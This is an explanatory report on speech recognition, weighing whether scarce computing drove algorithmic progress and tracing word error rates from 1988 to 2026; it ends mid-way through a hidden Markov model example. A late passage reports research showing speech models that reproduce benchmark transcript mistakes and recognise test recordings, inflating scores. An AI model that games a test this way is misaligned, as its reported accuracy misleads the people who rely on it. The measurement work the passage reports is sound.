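# Speech recognition, scarce computing and the share of progress due to algorithms

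## The scarcity claim and the measures it needs

Automatic speech recognition is the use of computers to convert speech into text. Dictation software, captioning and voice assistants depend on it. From the 1980s until about 2011, most recognisers used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states, each of which produces sound features with some probability. Deep neural networks then replaced part of this method and later nearly all of it. Current systems learn from very large collections of recorded speech.

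For about four decades of this history, researchers had far less computing power than their best methods could use. Speech recognition is therefore a good test of the claim that a field short of computing power makes most of its progress through better algorithms. That claim matters for technology policy and for forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI). An algorithmic gain here means better accuracy with the same computing and data, or the same accuracy with less of either. The algorithmic share is the fraction of total progress credited to better methods rather than to computing and data.

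### Two readings of the claim

On a causal reading, scarce computing pushes researchers to invent better methods than they would otherwise have found. On an arithmetic reading, if computing barely grows, it cannot account for much progress, so whatever progress the field makes is credited to algorithms by default. Only the causal reading implies that a field will invent more when computing becomes scarce, since the arithmetic reading could hold even in a field where invention had almost stopped.

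The bluntest version of the causal reading comes from the dispute over American export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released strong language models that it claimed to have trained cheaply, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) concluded that "scarcity fosters innovation", because engineers who could not improve performance by buying more chips had put their effort into efficient training. John Bansemer and Kyle Miller were more careful in *DeepSeek's release of an open weight frontier AI model*, a comment from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They wrote that limits on computing "likely catalysed some of these innovations", and named memory management and synthetic data as examples.

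Economists call the general idea induced innovation. When one input to production becomes expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. In that form, it is mainly a claim about the direction of invention. A shortage of computing should lead to methods that use less computing, but it may or may not raise the total amount of invention. This distinction matters for speech recognition because a recogniser can become much faster without making fewer mistakes.

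Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim disputed the causal reading a week after the Brookings piece, in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). They granted that scarcity may reward efficiency, but argued that it also limits how many experiments a laboratory can run and how far it can scale up the results. Well-supplied American companies also work on efficiency, and DeepSeek had built a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the controls arrived, so it was a poor example of a laboratory deprived of computing. They added that if having less computing led to better inventions, poorly funded start-ups would lead the industry. That last argument is weaker than the others, because start-ups are usually also short of staff, data and customers, and could invent good methods without leading the market.

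Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 methods used to train two open language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the number of arithmetic operations in the original experiments behind them. Nine of the methods took a negligible number, and about half needed no more computing than training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Plenty of invention is therefore possible with limited computing, but this is not evidence that the limits cause it. Barnett considers it plausible that scarcity encourages creativity but does not test the idea. His figures also exclude failed experiments and come from laboratories where computing was relatively abundant.

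Scarce computing may also affect which methods a laboratory picks. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in the field, cites an engineer on GPT-4.5 who said that many innovations look good at small scale and fail at large scale. The opposite can also happen, because an idea that works only on a big machine looks worthless on a small one. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) makes a related complaint that, over seventy years, AI researchers worked as if their computing would stay constant, and so built human knowledge of the problem into their programs. This helped for a while and then levelled off, and general methods that could use more computing overtook it. Speech recognition is one of his examples. In a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, systems full of expert knowledge about words and the vocal tract lost to statistical ones that did much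 more computation. Sutton's essay interprets history and offers no measurements, but if he is right, scarcity can lead researchers to develop ingenious methods that have little lasting value.

The arithmetic reading follows from how researchers usually compute shares. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) describes the procedure as subtracting the approximate contribution of hardware from overall progress. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) applies the same logic to the time that professionals save with language models. It attributes 56% of the saving to growth in computing and the remaining 44% to algorithms, a remainder that includes software optimisation and users' own learning. When the contribution of hardware is small, this procedure leaves a large share for algorithms, whatever that share consists of.

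Image recognition shows a similar pattern. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a statistical model to 124 image classifiers and estimated how much of the accuracy gain between well-known systems came from algorithms. They credited algorithms with 65 to 71% of the gain from AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the deep learning boom, to two successors from the mid-2010s, but with only 25 to 35% of the gain from those successors to later, much larger systems. They also found that methods that save computing had declined somewhat relative to methods that save data, and thought this consistent with computing budgets growing fast enough to offset the need for such savings. That explanation assumes that scarcity drives invention, but the same numbers would result if researchers had kept inventing at a steady rate while computing grew faster.

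None of these works establishes the scarcity claim for whole fields. The causal statements cover a few Chinese firms over a few years, and the image results cover one task. The broader claim is an inference from measured shares.

### The level of computing and its growth

A field can be short of computing, in the sense that its methods could use more, even while its computing grows very fast. Weather forecasting was short of computing throughout the period from 1956 to 2017, though its growth was among the fastest of any field. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) report in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* that the American weather agency's computing power grew nearly a trillion-fold over those years. Forecasters still wanted models with a resolution of one kilometre, which would have needed about 2,000 times as much computing again.

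A share depends on growth. Suppose that over some period a field's computing grows by a factor C and its algorithms improve so that each operation does the work of A operations before. The two gains multiply, so the total is C × A. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, and the algorithmic share becomes

log A / (log C + log A).

If computing grows 1,000-fold and algorithms improve 10-fold, the total gain is 10,000-fold, or four powers of ten. Computing supplies three of these and algorithms one, so algorithms account for a quarter of the gain. The formula does not include the starting level of computing, as four hypothetical fields show.

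| Invented field | Computing at start (units) | Growth in computing | Algorithmic gain | Total gain | Algorithmic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, fast growth | 1 | 1,000× | 10× | 10,000× | 25% |
| Rich, fast growth | 1,000,000 | 1,000× | 10× | 10,000× | 25% |
| Poor, slower growth | 1 | 10× | 10× | 100× | 50% |
| Rich, almost no growth | 1,000,000 | 1.2× | 2× | 2.4× | 79% |

The highest share in the table belongs to a field that has plentiful computing but has made little progress. A claim that algorithms supplied 79% of a field's progress is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much progress the field made and how fast its computing was growing at the time.

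*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) provides a real example of the same calculation. It estimates that "effective compute" (physical computing multiplied by algorithmic gain) has grown about 22 billion-fold since 2014, with slightly under two-thirds of that growth due to physical computing. If the fraction were exactly two-thirds, computing would have grown about 8 million-fold and algorithms would have improved about 2,800-fold, so even a very large algorithmic gain can be a minority share of the total.

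Growth in computing also has to be measured separately for each field. Thompson and his co-authors found that the computing used for chess programs rose 38% a year from 1957 to 2019, while the computing used for Go programs doubled every year after 1990, even though both sets of programmers could buy the same chips. It would therefore be unsafe to assume that speech recognisers used all of the general improvement in processors.

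The formula's weakness is that it treats A as a fixed number, when some methods are scale-dependent, meaning that their advantage over a rival grows with computing or data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older kind of network, the LSTM. According to Epoch AI's account of the experiments, the transformer needed 6.3 times less computing than the LSTM at a budget of 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly distinguishes advances that already help small models, such as layer normalisation (a way of rescaling the signals inside a network), from advances whose benefit emerges only as computing increases. In a field short of computing, a scale-dependent method may go unused for years because its advantage is still too small. When more computing becomes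 available and the method starts to outperform its rivals, a simple split between algorithms and computing will credit algorithms with a gain that depended on the extra computing.

### Word error rate

Speech researchers score a recogniser by comparing its output with a careful human transcript. A scoring program lines up the two texts so as to find the smallest number of errors, and sorts those errors into substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I). With N as the number of words that the speaker actually said, the word error rate, or WER, is

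WER = (S + D + I) / N.

Suppose someone says "she said the train to Leeds leaves at half nine", which is ten words, and the recogniser prints "she said that the train to leads leaves half nine". The word "that" is an insertion, "leads" for "Leeds" is a substitution, and the missing "at" is a deletion. Three errors over ten spoken words make a WER of 30%. WER counts all errors equally, so the missing "at", which no reader would be bothered by, raises it as much as the wrong place name.

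The WER can exceed 100%, because N counts only the words spoken and nothing limits how many words a recogniser may add. If the speaker says "no" and the output is "I don't know", the scorer counts one substitution and two insertions against one spoken word, giving a WER of 300%. So 100% minus WER is not quite the percentage of words a system got right, although people often treat it that way.

Researchers usually report improvement as a relative reduction, which is the fall in WER divided by the starting WER. A drop from 40% to 30% and a drop from 8% to 6% are both relative reductions of 25%, though the first is ten percentage points and the second is two. Absolute points would make advances on easy tasks look small, because a system at 8% can improve by at most eight points. Relative reductions also multiply, so five successive reductions of 10% leave 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the original errors.

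The choice of unit can determine whether a field seems to be slowing down. If a recogniser's error rate falls from 20% to 10% and then to 5%, the second gain is half the first in percentage points but equal to it in relative terms. Grace writes that progress that slows by one measure always accelerates by some other, and that a percentage point of accuracy in machine translation is arguably worth much more near 90% than near 30%.

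### The cost of training and the cost of decoding

A speech recogniser uses computing at two stages. In training, the developer fits the model to recorded speech, and must do so again each time the model is rebuilt. In decoding, the recogniser searches for the word sequence that best fits a new recording, so it needs computing for every recording it processes. A shortage of computing can limit either stage. A laboratory with one fast machine may train a model that needs more computing to run than any customer has, while a model that runs on little computing may have taken months to train.

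The usual measure of decoding time is the real-time factor, the processing time divided by the length of the recording. A system that takes thirty minutes to process a ten-minute recording has a real-time factor of 3, and one that takes five minutes has a factor of 0.5. Live captioning needs a factor below 1, since a slower system keeps falling further behind the speaker. The factor depends on both the program and the machine. If it falls from 10 to 1 between two years, the program, the processor or both may have improved, and only a test of both programs on the same machine can separate the two effects.

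For neural networks there is a simple estimate of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to fit a model. Speech systems commonly cut sound into short overlapping frames, one every hundredth of a second, which makes 100 frames a second and 360,000 an hour. In a plain network each parameter, or adjustable weight, takes part in one multiplication and one addition per frame, so running the network forward costs about 2 operations per parameter. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each weight. As Erdil and Besiroglu explain, the backward pass involves two calculations that each cost about as much as the forward one, so a full training step costs three times the forward pass, or about 6 operations per parameter. That gives

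training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training frames × passes through the data.

Training a hypothetical network with 10 million parameters in ten passes over 300 hours of speech, or 108 million frames, would take about 6.5 × 10¹⁶ operations. A machine that sustains a billion operations a second would need about two years, and one that sustains a trillion would need 18 hours. Decoding needs only the forward pass, which takes 2 × 10 million operations per frame. At 100 frames a second, that is 2 billion operations for each second of speech. On the slower machine, the network would have a real-time factor of 2, not counting the search over word sequences.

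The estimate is accurate to within a small factor at best. Convolutional networks use each weight many times per frame and so need more compute, while models that merge neighbouring frames early need less. Systems that combine hidden Markov models with other ways of scoring sounds need a different count. The formula also covers only one training run, whereas a research group uses compute on all its failed runs as well.

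These measures also distinguish two kinds of algorithmic gain that are often both called "better algorithms". A method that halves the real-time factor on the same machine at the same WER saves computing, while one that cuts WER with the same computing and data improves accuracy. If scarcity leads inventors to save whatever is scarce, speech recognition should show many gains of the first kind, but not necessarily of the second.

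### Grace's survey of six fields

Grace's report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is an early attempt to compare algorithmic and hardware progress across fields. She looked at Boolean satisfiability (finding values that make a logical formula true), game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. She found that algorithmic gains were roughly 50 to 100% as large as hardware gains. Algorithms therefore contributed about a third to a half of the combined progress, which is less than "most".

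The evidence behind the headline claim is uneven. Chess programs had gained around fifty Elo rating points a year over four decades, and very noisy estimates were consistent with hardware supplying half of that gain. The estimates of hardware's share for Go and a set of physics simulations were also about half. In factoring, the size of the largest number factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades while computing power rose ten-thousand-fold, but Grace could not tell how much of the growth was due to hardware. For one class of linear programming problems, which ask for the best plan under a set of constraints, she cites a 3,300-fold speed-up from algorithms and a 1,600-fold speed-up from hardware, an algorithmic share of 52% on the logarithmic scale.

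Erdil and Besiroglu describe a later test of similar software, which ran new solvers on old machines and old solvers on new ones. Hardware had become about 20 times faster, and algorithms had improved about 9 times on linear problems and about 50 times on those that also require whole-number answers. Algorithms therefore account for 42% of the progress on the first kind of problem and 57% on the second. These shares agree with Grace's range and give it some support for optimisation software, but she warned that fields with good records may improve unusually fast. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats her estimate "with low confidence" and notes that its points date from 2013.

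Machine learning did not fit the pattern. Grace found that gains in percentage accuracy had shrunk steeply over recent decades, though some vision tasks improved faster. The computer scientist Ernest Davis told her colleague that in language processing a trivial method often does fairly well, moderate effort brings a clear improvement, and after that large amounts of data and tuning bring smaller and smaller gains. Roger K. Moore, a speech researcher, thought in 2012 that error rates for conversational speech were approaching a floor between 20 and 50%.

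Grace offers little evidence on speech that could settle the matter. She reprints a chart of error rates from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency that ran the official American evaluations, and two graphs of WER against the amount of training data. In the studies behind those graphs, which used broadcast news, WER fell by a constant number of points each time the training data grew by a constant factor. Moore's extrapolation reached zero errors only after between 600,000 and 10 million hours of speech, and the lower figure is equivalent to 68 years of continuous sound. Grace does not divide the fall in speech errors between hardware and algorithms, so her estimate of a third to a half is not based on speech data.

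## Error rates from 1988 to 2026

No single test covers the whole history of speech recognition. DARPA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organised the main American evaluations from the late 1980s, and moved on to a harder kind of speech each time recognisers became good at the current one. The longest series of comparable results covers telephone conversations, from 2000 to 2022. The most recent figures come from public leaderboards, which average WER over several collections of recordings.

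### Successive tests

Resource Management, a test that dates from 1988, used recordings of people reading aloud questions about naval ships, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Carnegie Mellon University's Sphinx was among the first systems to do well on it. In *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, Reddy describes Sphinx as the first recogniser to work for speakers whose voices were not in its training data, though he led the group that built it. Its successor, Sphinx-II, was the most accurate system in DARPA's 1992 evaluation.

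The evaluations then turned to people reading articles from the *Wall Street Journal*, which required a vocabulary of many thousands of words, and later to radio and television news, which added interviews, music and background noise. Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers on assigned topics, was harder still because the speakers talked spontaneously, hesitating, repeating words and abandoning sentences halfway. These stages overlapped by several years.

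Each move to a harder test raised the best error rate, although the recognisers had not become worse. Estimates of human accuracy show how large this effect can be. A 1997 study by Richard Lippmann, cited in *Human and Automatic Speech Recognition Performance on German Oral History Interviews* (Gref, Matthiesen and colleagues, 2022), put the human WER at about 1% on the *Wall Street Journal* recordings and about 4% on Switchboard. A chart that followed a human listener from the first test to the second would therefore show the error rate quadrupling. A chart of the best recogniser on each year's main test hides fast progress within each task in the same way.

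Following a single test has the opposite weakness. Grace points out that it is easier to measure voice recognition's progress under specific conditions than to measure how many conditions it works well in. Results on well-defined tests therefore tend to overstate the progress users care about.

### Telephone speech since 1995

Hub5'00, the test set of NIST's 2000 evaluation, contains 2.1 hours of calls between strangers (the Switchboard part) and 1.6 hours of calls between friends and relatives (the CallHome part). The Switchboard part has about 21,400 words from 40 speakers, so a difference of 0.1 percentage points in error rate between two systems amounts to about 21 words.

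Most of the telephone results below come from a short history in *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015). The two earliest figures come from the abstract of a 1995 paper, which the linguistics blog Language Log reprinted.

| Date | System | Test set | Training hours (where stated) | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1995 | Typical systems | Early Switchboard tests | – | about 70% |
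| 1995 | Improved research system | Early Switchboard tests | – | about 50% |
| 1995 | IBM | Early Switchboard tests | – | 43% |
| 2000 | Cambridge University | Hub5'00, Switchboard half | – | 19.3% |
| 2004 | IBM | DARPA's 2004 telephone evaluation | – | 15.2% |
| Before 2015 | IBM's previous best | Hub5'00, Switchboard half | 262 | 10.4% |
| 2015 | IBM | Hub5'00, Switchboard half | 1,975 | 8.0% |
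| 2016 | Microsoft | Hub5'00, Switchboard half | – | slightly below 5.9% |
| By 2022 | IBM | Hub5'00, Switchboard half | – | 4.3% |
| March 2026 | Cohere Transcribe | Open ASR Leaderboard, average of eight English sets | – | 5.42% |
| Spring 2026 | IBM Granite Speech 4.1 2B | Open ASR Leaderboard, average of eight English sets | 174,000 | 5.33% |
| September 2026 | StepFun StepAudio 3 ASR | Artificial Analysis index | – | 1.7% |
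| October 2026 | Nvidia Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe | Open ASR Leaderboard average | – | 5.33% |

Only the results on the Switchboard half of Hub5'00 are directly comparable. The 1995 systems predate that test, and IBM's 2004 system transcribed a different set of calls. The fall from 43% to 19.3% in five years was large, but some of it may reflect differences in how hard the recordings were. The Open ASR Leaderboard does not include Switchboard, so its 5.42% does not mean that recognisers have become worse since 2022.

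On Hub5'00, WER fell from 19.3% in 2000 to 8.0% in 2015, a relative reduction of 59%, and then to 4.3% by 2022, a further 46%. The second drop was smaller in percentage points (3.7, compared with 11.3), but the relative reduction per year rose from just under 6% to at least 8%.

None of these steps is a controlled comparison. For instance, IBM trained its 8.0% system on more than seven times as much transcribed speech as its 10.4% system, and also changed its networks and language model. The benchmark results therefore show how much accuracy improved, but not which changes improved it.

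### The apparent halt of the 2000s

Progress on telephone speech seemed to stop after 2004. Saon and colleagues call IBM's system, which had a 15.2% error rate, the high point of recognisers that used Gaussian mixture models. They list no better result until groups began switching to deep neural networks in 2011. Several groups then reached 12 to 14% on Hub5'00 with much simpler systems. After most of a decade, these error rates were only about 8 to 21% lower than IBM's in relative terms, though IBM's system was tested on different calls.

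The halt is partly due to how the field kept its records. After 2004, the official evaluations switched from telephone calls to meetings, where several people talk at once and the microphone may be across the room. Research groups had less reason to compete on Switchboard, and error rates on meetings were much higher. But accuracy on telephone speech did stall enough for the simpler neural systems to overtake the best older ones.

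Moore's 2012 forecast that error rates would stop falling somewhere between 20 and 50% came at the end of this period. It was wrong for telephone speech. IBM's 2004 system had already gone below 20%, and in 2015 the company reported 8.0%.

Moore's range of 20 to 50% held for longer in other kinds of conversation. Gref and colleagues collected published error rates for oral history interviews, in which mostly elderly people talk about their lives, often with strong accents or emotion and recorded on old equipment. Dutch interviews had a WER above 40% in 2013, American ones 38.5% in 2016 and Czech ones 42.0% in 2018. A 2019 system reached 21.7% on English interviews with Holocaust survivors, and in 2022 Gref's team reached 23.9% on noisy German interviews and 15.6% on cleaner, more recent ones. These results come from different languages and recordings, so they do not form a trend, but they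 suggest that Moore's range was a fair description of difficult conversational speech for most of the decade after 2012, though he was wrong to treat it as a limit on how low error rates could go.

Forecasters who expected progress were also surprised. Saon and colleagues predicted in 2015 that machines would match human accuracy on Switchboard within ten years, probably after training data had grown by several orders of magnitude. Microsoft claimed to have matched human accuracy the following year. Xuedong Huang, who announced the result, wrote in a comment on Language Log's *Human parity in conversational speech recognition* (2016) that he had not believed it possible that year.

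### Human parity and its critics

Microsoft's claim depended on a new measurement of human accuracy. The company sent the Hub5'00 recordings to a commercial transcription service, where one professional transcribed each segment and a second corrected the result. The corrected transcripts had a WER of 5.9% on the Switchboard half and 11.3% on the CallHome half when scored against the official transcripts. Microsoft's recogniser made slightly fewer errors on both.

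IBM's researchers thought 5.9% was too high and repeated the measurement in 2017. According to Gref and colleagues, three people transcribed each segment independently, and a fourth checked and corrected their work. This gave a human WER of 5.1% to 5.6%, depending on the transcriber. Lippmann's earlier estimate was about 4%. By either of these measures, Microsoft's 2016 system had not reached human accuracy. The human estimates differ by less than two percentage points, but the choice between them determines whether the system matched people. Microsoft and IBM, which made the later measurements, were competing for the record.

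The official transcripts were also made by people and contain mistakes. For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) hired a linguist to correct the transcripts and changed the scoring rules. The official software expanded every contraction, turning "I'm" into "I am", so one mistake could count twice. It also penalised commercial systems designed to leave out sounds such as "uh-huh".

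These changes cut the error rate of IBM's record-setting system from 4.63% to 2.30%, so about half of its apparent errors came from the transcripts and the scoring. The error rates of commercial services also fell, from 11.10% to 6.42% for Google, 8.25% to 5.01% for Amazon and 8.62% to 4.50% for Microsoft. Two careful human transcription services, which charged $1.25 and $2.75 a minute, had error rates of 4.84% and 4.33% under the corrected rules. Two other human services, which charged $0.79 and $2.00 a minute, had error rates of about 12 to 13%, mainly because they left words out. The researchers had to score these two by a slightly different method.

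The corrected scores strengthen the case that a research system could beat paid transcribers on this test. They also put the best commercial services close to the more careful human transcribers. But NIST's rules allowed research systems, including IBM's, to use the start and end points of each utterance, which would be unavailable in ordinary use. When Faria and colleagues gave Google's service the same information, its WER fell from 6.42% to 5.09%.

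In the paper that reported the 4.3% record, IBM's researchers acknowledged other advantages. Most of the test speakers also appear in the training data, and the researchers chose some of the system's settings by checking which worked best on the test set. Both practices make a score better than it would be on new calls with unfamiliar speakers. Many earlier Switchboard systems used the same training recordings.

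Gref and colleagues add that the public sometimes mistook 5.1 to 5.9% for a general human error rate. That range applies only to these calls, and Microsoft's professional transcribers made almost twice as many errors on CallHome. On the German interviews, three historians separately corrected the same machine transcript, and the differences between their versions gave a human WER of 8.7%. The best machine result on those recordings was 15.6%, nearly double that. Because the historians started from the same transcript, they may have left in some of the same mistakes, so the true human rate could be higher.

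### Leaderboards in 2026

Because one test set can mislead so badly, recent comparisons average over several. The most prominent is the Open ASR Leaderboard, which the AI company Hugging Face launched in 2023. The leaderboard runs each openly available model on the same hardware and normalises every transcript before scoring, for example by removing punctuation and filler words (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025, *Open ASR Leaderboard*). Its main English ranking averages results from eight test sets, including audiobooks, meetings, company earnings calls and speeches in the European Parliament.

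At the end of March 2026, Cohere Transcribe led the Open ASR leaderboard with a word error rate (WER) of 5.42%, followed by Zoom's Scribe v1 at 5.47% and IBM's Granite Speech 4.0 1B at 5.52%. OpenAI's Whisper large-v3, for several years the usual open model, had 7.44%. The Decoder's *Open ASR leaderboard tests more than 60 speech recognition models* covered an earlier edition, which Nvidia's Canary Qwen 2.5B led with 5.63%, a score that put it fourth in March. Some slightly less accurate systems are very fast. Nvidia's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 had a WER of 6.05% and processed 3,390 hours of audio per hour of computing on a single A100 chip, a real-time factor of about 0.0003.

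By October a new Nvidia model, Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe, led the open-weight systems with 5.33%, according to InfoCity's *Nvidia представила открытую ИИ-модель Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe для распознавания речи* (2026). That is 0.09 points below Cohere's 5.42%, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because during the year the leaderboard dropped TED-LIUM, a set of recorded talks on which Cohere's model had a WER of 2.49%. Without it, Cohere's average rises to 5.84%. Another open model, ARK-ASR-3B, had a reported 5.04% in July, so 5.33% could lead in October only if the average or the list of entrants had changed again.

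Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a separate index with lower error rates. Nemotron scored 2.81% on it, about half its WER on the Open ASR Leaderboard. In September, 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026) reported that the Chinese company StepFun had taken first place among systems that transcribe complete recordings rather than live speech. StepFun's model scored 1.7%, down from 4.7% for its previous one.

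Models can also gain on public tests by learning the tests' peculiarities. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026), from the voice AI company Hume, examined 11 open models on VoxPopuli, the European Parliament set, whose official transcripts contain many mistakes. It used four of the models to find places where the transcript contradicts the sound, and scored each of the four only on mistakes that the other three had all flagged. The flagged mistakes affected about 3% of all words. In one clip the speaker says "Thank you, Mr. President", but the official transcript omits the thanks, as do six of the 11 models.

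*Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, an accompanying article by Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird, reports that the affected models reproduced mistakes in the official transcripts 18 to 30% of the time. The models with the lowest WER did so most often. When the researchers silenced numbers in LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook recordings, some of the strongest models still produced the correct number in roughly 30 to 40% of cases. Several models did this less often on new recordings of the same kind, which suggests that they had learned to recognise the test itself and were not just guessing from context. In the commonly used version of VoxPopuli, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training data, the same flaw that critics found in Switchboard.

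As a rough estimate, a model that reproduces 30% of mistakes affecting 3% of words would lower its WER on VoxPopuli by about 0.9 points and its average over eight test sets by about 0.1 points. That is more than the gap between first and second place in March, but far less than the two-point gap between Whisper and the leaders. The order at the top of the leaderboard is therefore unreliable, but the general improvement since Whisper is probably real, unless the models gained similar advantages on the other sets.

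In May 2026 the leaderboard's organisers added private recordings that developers cannot download, as Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) explains. The recordings include scripted and conversational speech in American, British, Australian, Canadian and Indian accents. The default average leaves them out. As of July, including them moved Zoom's system from fourth place to first.

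### Meetings, accents and less common languages

The averages combine very different results. Cohere Transcribe has a WER of 1.25% on clean audiobook recordings, 8.13% on meetings and 10.86% on earnings calls. On recordings longer than 30 seconds, Srivastav and colleagues found that the best system, ElevenLabs' Scribe v2, had an average WER of 7.32%, and the best open system, Cohere Transcribe, averaged 9.73%. Scribe v2 averaged 2.67% in German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese, but much of that test consists of people reading aloud.

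Distance from the microphone remains a serious problem. In 2026, Hugging Face and the acoustics company Treble Technologies opened a leaderboard for speech recorded across a room. According to the summary *FFASR Leaderboard*, error rates in heavy background noise are consistently several times those for the same speech recorded close up. In Voice AI Space's *Treble and Hugging Face Launch FFASR Benchmark*, IBM's George Saon, whose team set several of the Switchboard records, welcomed the test and said speech recognition was not a solved problem. Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals*, tested Whisper on the kind of sentences in noise that audiologists use to diagnose hearing loss. The largest version performed like a person with mild hearing impairment on unpredictable American English sentences and did worse in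 German.

Young children's speech is even harder to recognise. DrivenData's *Speech Recognition for Early Learning* presents an open model trained specifically on children's speech. The model's WER is 5% for speakers aged 12 and over, about 10% for ages 5 to 11, and 31% for ages 3 and 4. Whisper made more errors in every age group.

Rankings also change with the language. The Russian company MWS AI tested open models on 38 hours of Russian speech that included customer service calls, strings of numbers and background noise. In the results reported in CNews' *MWS AI открыла свой инструмент для оценки моделей распознавания речи* (2026), GigaAM v3, from the Russian bank Sber, had a WER of 7.42%. Nvidia is near the top of the English leaderboard, but its Parakeet model had a WER of 15.83% on the Russian test and a Nemotron model had 25.52%.

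Dialects can cause a similar gap within one language. In *Lithuanian Dialect Speech Recognition Study* (Jarašiūnas, 2026), the Vilnius company Digisensus adapted Parakeet to Lithuanian with 420 hours of telephone speech. The adapted model had a WER of 10.61% on similar telephone calls but 41.62% on regional dialects. Adding 82 hours of dialect recordings cut the dialect WER to 31.30%, whereas adding the same amount of other spontaneous speech cut it only to 40.04%. Even with the dialect recordings, the model had a WER of about 39% on customer service calls from speakers who were not in its training data.

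A low WER can also hide errors that matter to users. In *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard*, Zhong and Bezzam (2026) tested recognisers on workplace recordings that contain phone numbers, file paths and other values that must be exactly right. Whisper large-v3 and Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 both had a WER of about 10%, but Whisper transcribed 87% of these values correctly and Parakeet 79%.

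## How hidden Markov model recognisers work and what they cost to run

A recogniser based on hidden Markov models (HMMs) gives each candidate sentence two scores, one for how well it fits the sound and one for how likely someone is to say it, and searches for the sentence with the best combined score. A typical large system from around the year 2000 needed about 1.5 billion arithmetic operations for each second of speech, unless it skipped some of the work. James Baker at Carnegie Mellon University and Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM began applying HMMs to speech in the early 1970s.

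### From sound to words

The recogniser divides speech into frames, one every 10 milliseconds. For each frame, it takes a window of sound about 25 milliseconds long, measures the energy at different frequencies, and condenses the measurements into a short list of numbers called features. A common list has 39 features, of which 13 describe the spectrum, 13 describe how fast those numbers are changing, and 13 describe how fast the change itself is changing.

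Let X be the sequence of frames and W a candidate word sequence. The recogniser should output the W that is most probable given X. By Bayes' rule,

P(W|X) = P(X|W) P(W) / P(X).

P(X) is the same for every candidate W, so the recogniser looks for the W that maximises P(X|W)P(W). The acoustic model supplies P(X|W), the probability of the sound if someone said those words. The language model supplies P(W), the probability that someone would say them. "The train leaves at eight" and "the train leaves at ate" sound identical, so the recogniser can only use P(W) to choose between them.

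The acoustic model represents each basic sound, or phone, with a small HMM. English has about 45 phones. Each HMM has three states, which correspond roughly to the beginning, middle and end of the phone. At every frame the model either stays in its current state or moves to the next, and the state determines how probable each possible set of features is. A pronunciation dictionary lists the phones in each word. Joining their models in order gives a model of the word, and joining word models gives a model of a sentence.

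The sound of a phone depends on its neighbours. The vowel in "mood" differs slightly from the vowel in "cool" because the surrounding consonants change it. Large systems therefore use a separate model for each phone between each possible pair of neighbours. With about 50 phones, this makes 50³, or 125,000, models. Jelinek, in his 2009 talk *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, called this "an intolerable number" to use or to estimate from data. His group used decision trees to sort contexts by a series of yes-or-no questions about the neighbouring sounds, so that similar contexts could share the same states. Young (2013), in *Statistical Modelling in Continuous Speech Recognition (CSR)*, a review that dates from around 2001, puts the number of shared states in a large system at 5,000 to 10,000.

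Each state scores a frame with a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), a weighted sum of bell curves:

b(x) = c₁ N(x; μ₁, σ₁²) + … + c_M N(x; μ_M, σ_M²).

Here x is the frame's list of features, each N is a bell curve with its own means μ and variances σ², and the weights c add up to 1. A single curve would fit badly, because men, women and speakers with different accents produce the same phone in different ways. Young says 10 to 32 curves per state is typical. Each curve treats the 39 features as uncorrelated, which is only partly true. A curve that allowed for every correlation would need 780 variances and covariances instead of 39 variances, and roughly twenty times as much arithmetic.

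The usual language model is an n-gram, which predicts each word from the few words before it. A trigram uses the previous two:

P(W) = product over k of P(w_k | w_{k−2}, w_{k−1}).

Developers estimate these probabilities by counting word sequences in a large body of text. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 1.25 × 10¹⁴ trigrams, so most of them never occur in any training text. If the model gave those a probability of zero, the recogniser could never output them, however clearly someone said them. IBM's first remedy was to take a weighted average of three estimates, one based on the previous two words, one on the previous word and one on the word's overall frequency.

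An n-gram also misses connections between distant words. In Young's example, "the warden" is a good clue to "locked" in "the warden locked the cell door". In "the warden with a limp locked the cell door", a trigram predicts "locked" from only "a limp", which is a poor clue.

### A two-state example

A toy model of the word "see" shows how the search and the training work. It has one state for the consonant (S) and one for the vowel (E), and each frame has a single label, either "hiss" or "tone". State S produces hiss with probability 0.8 and tone with probability 0.2, while state E does the reverse. The model starts in S. At each later frame it either stays in S or moves to E, each with probability 0.5, and once in E it stays there.

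Suppose a recording has three frames, labelled hiss, hiss and tone. The states are called "hidden" because the labels do not show which state produced each frame. Three paths through the states are possible.

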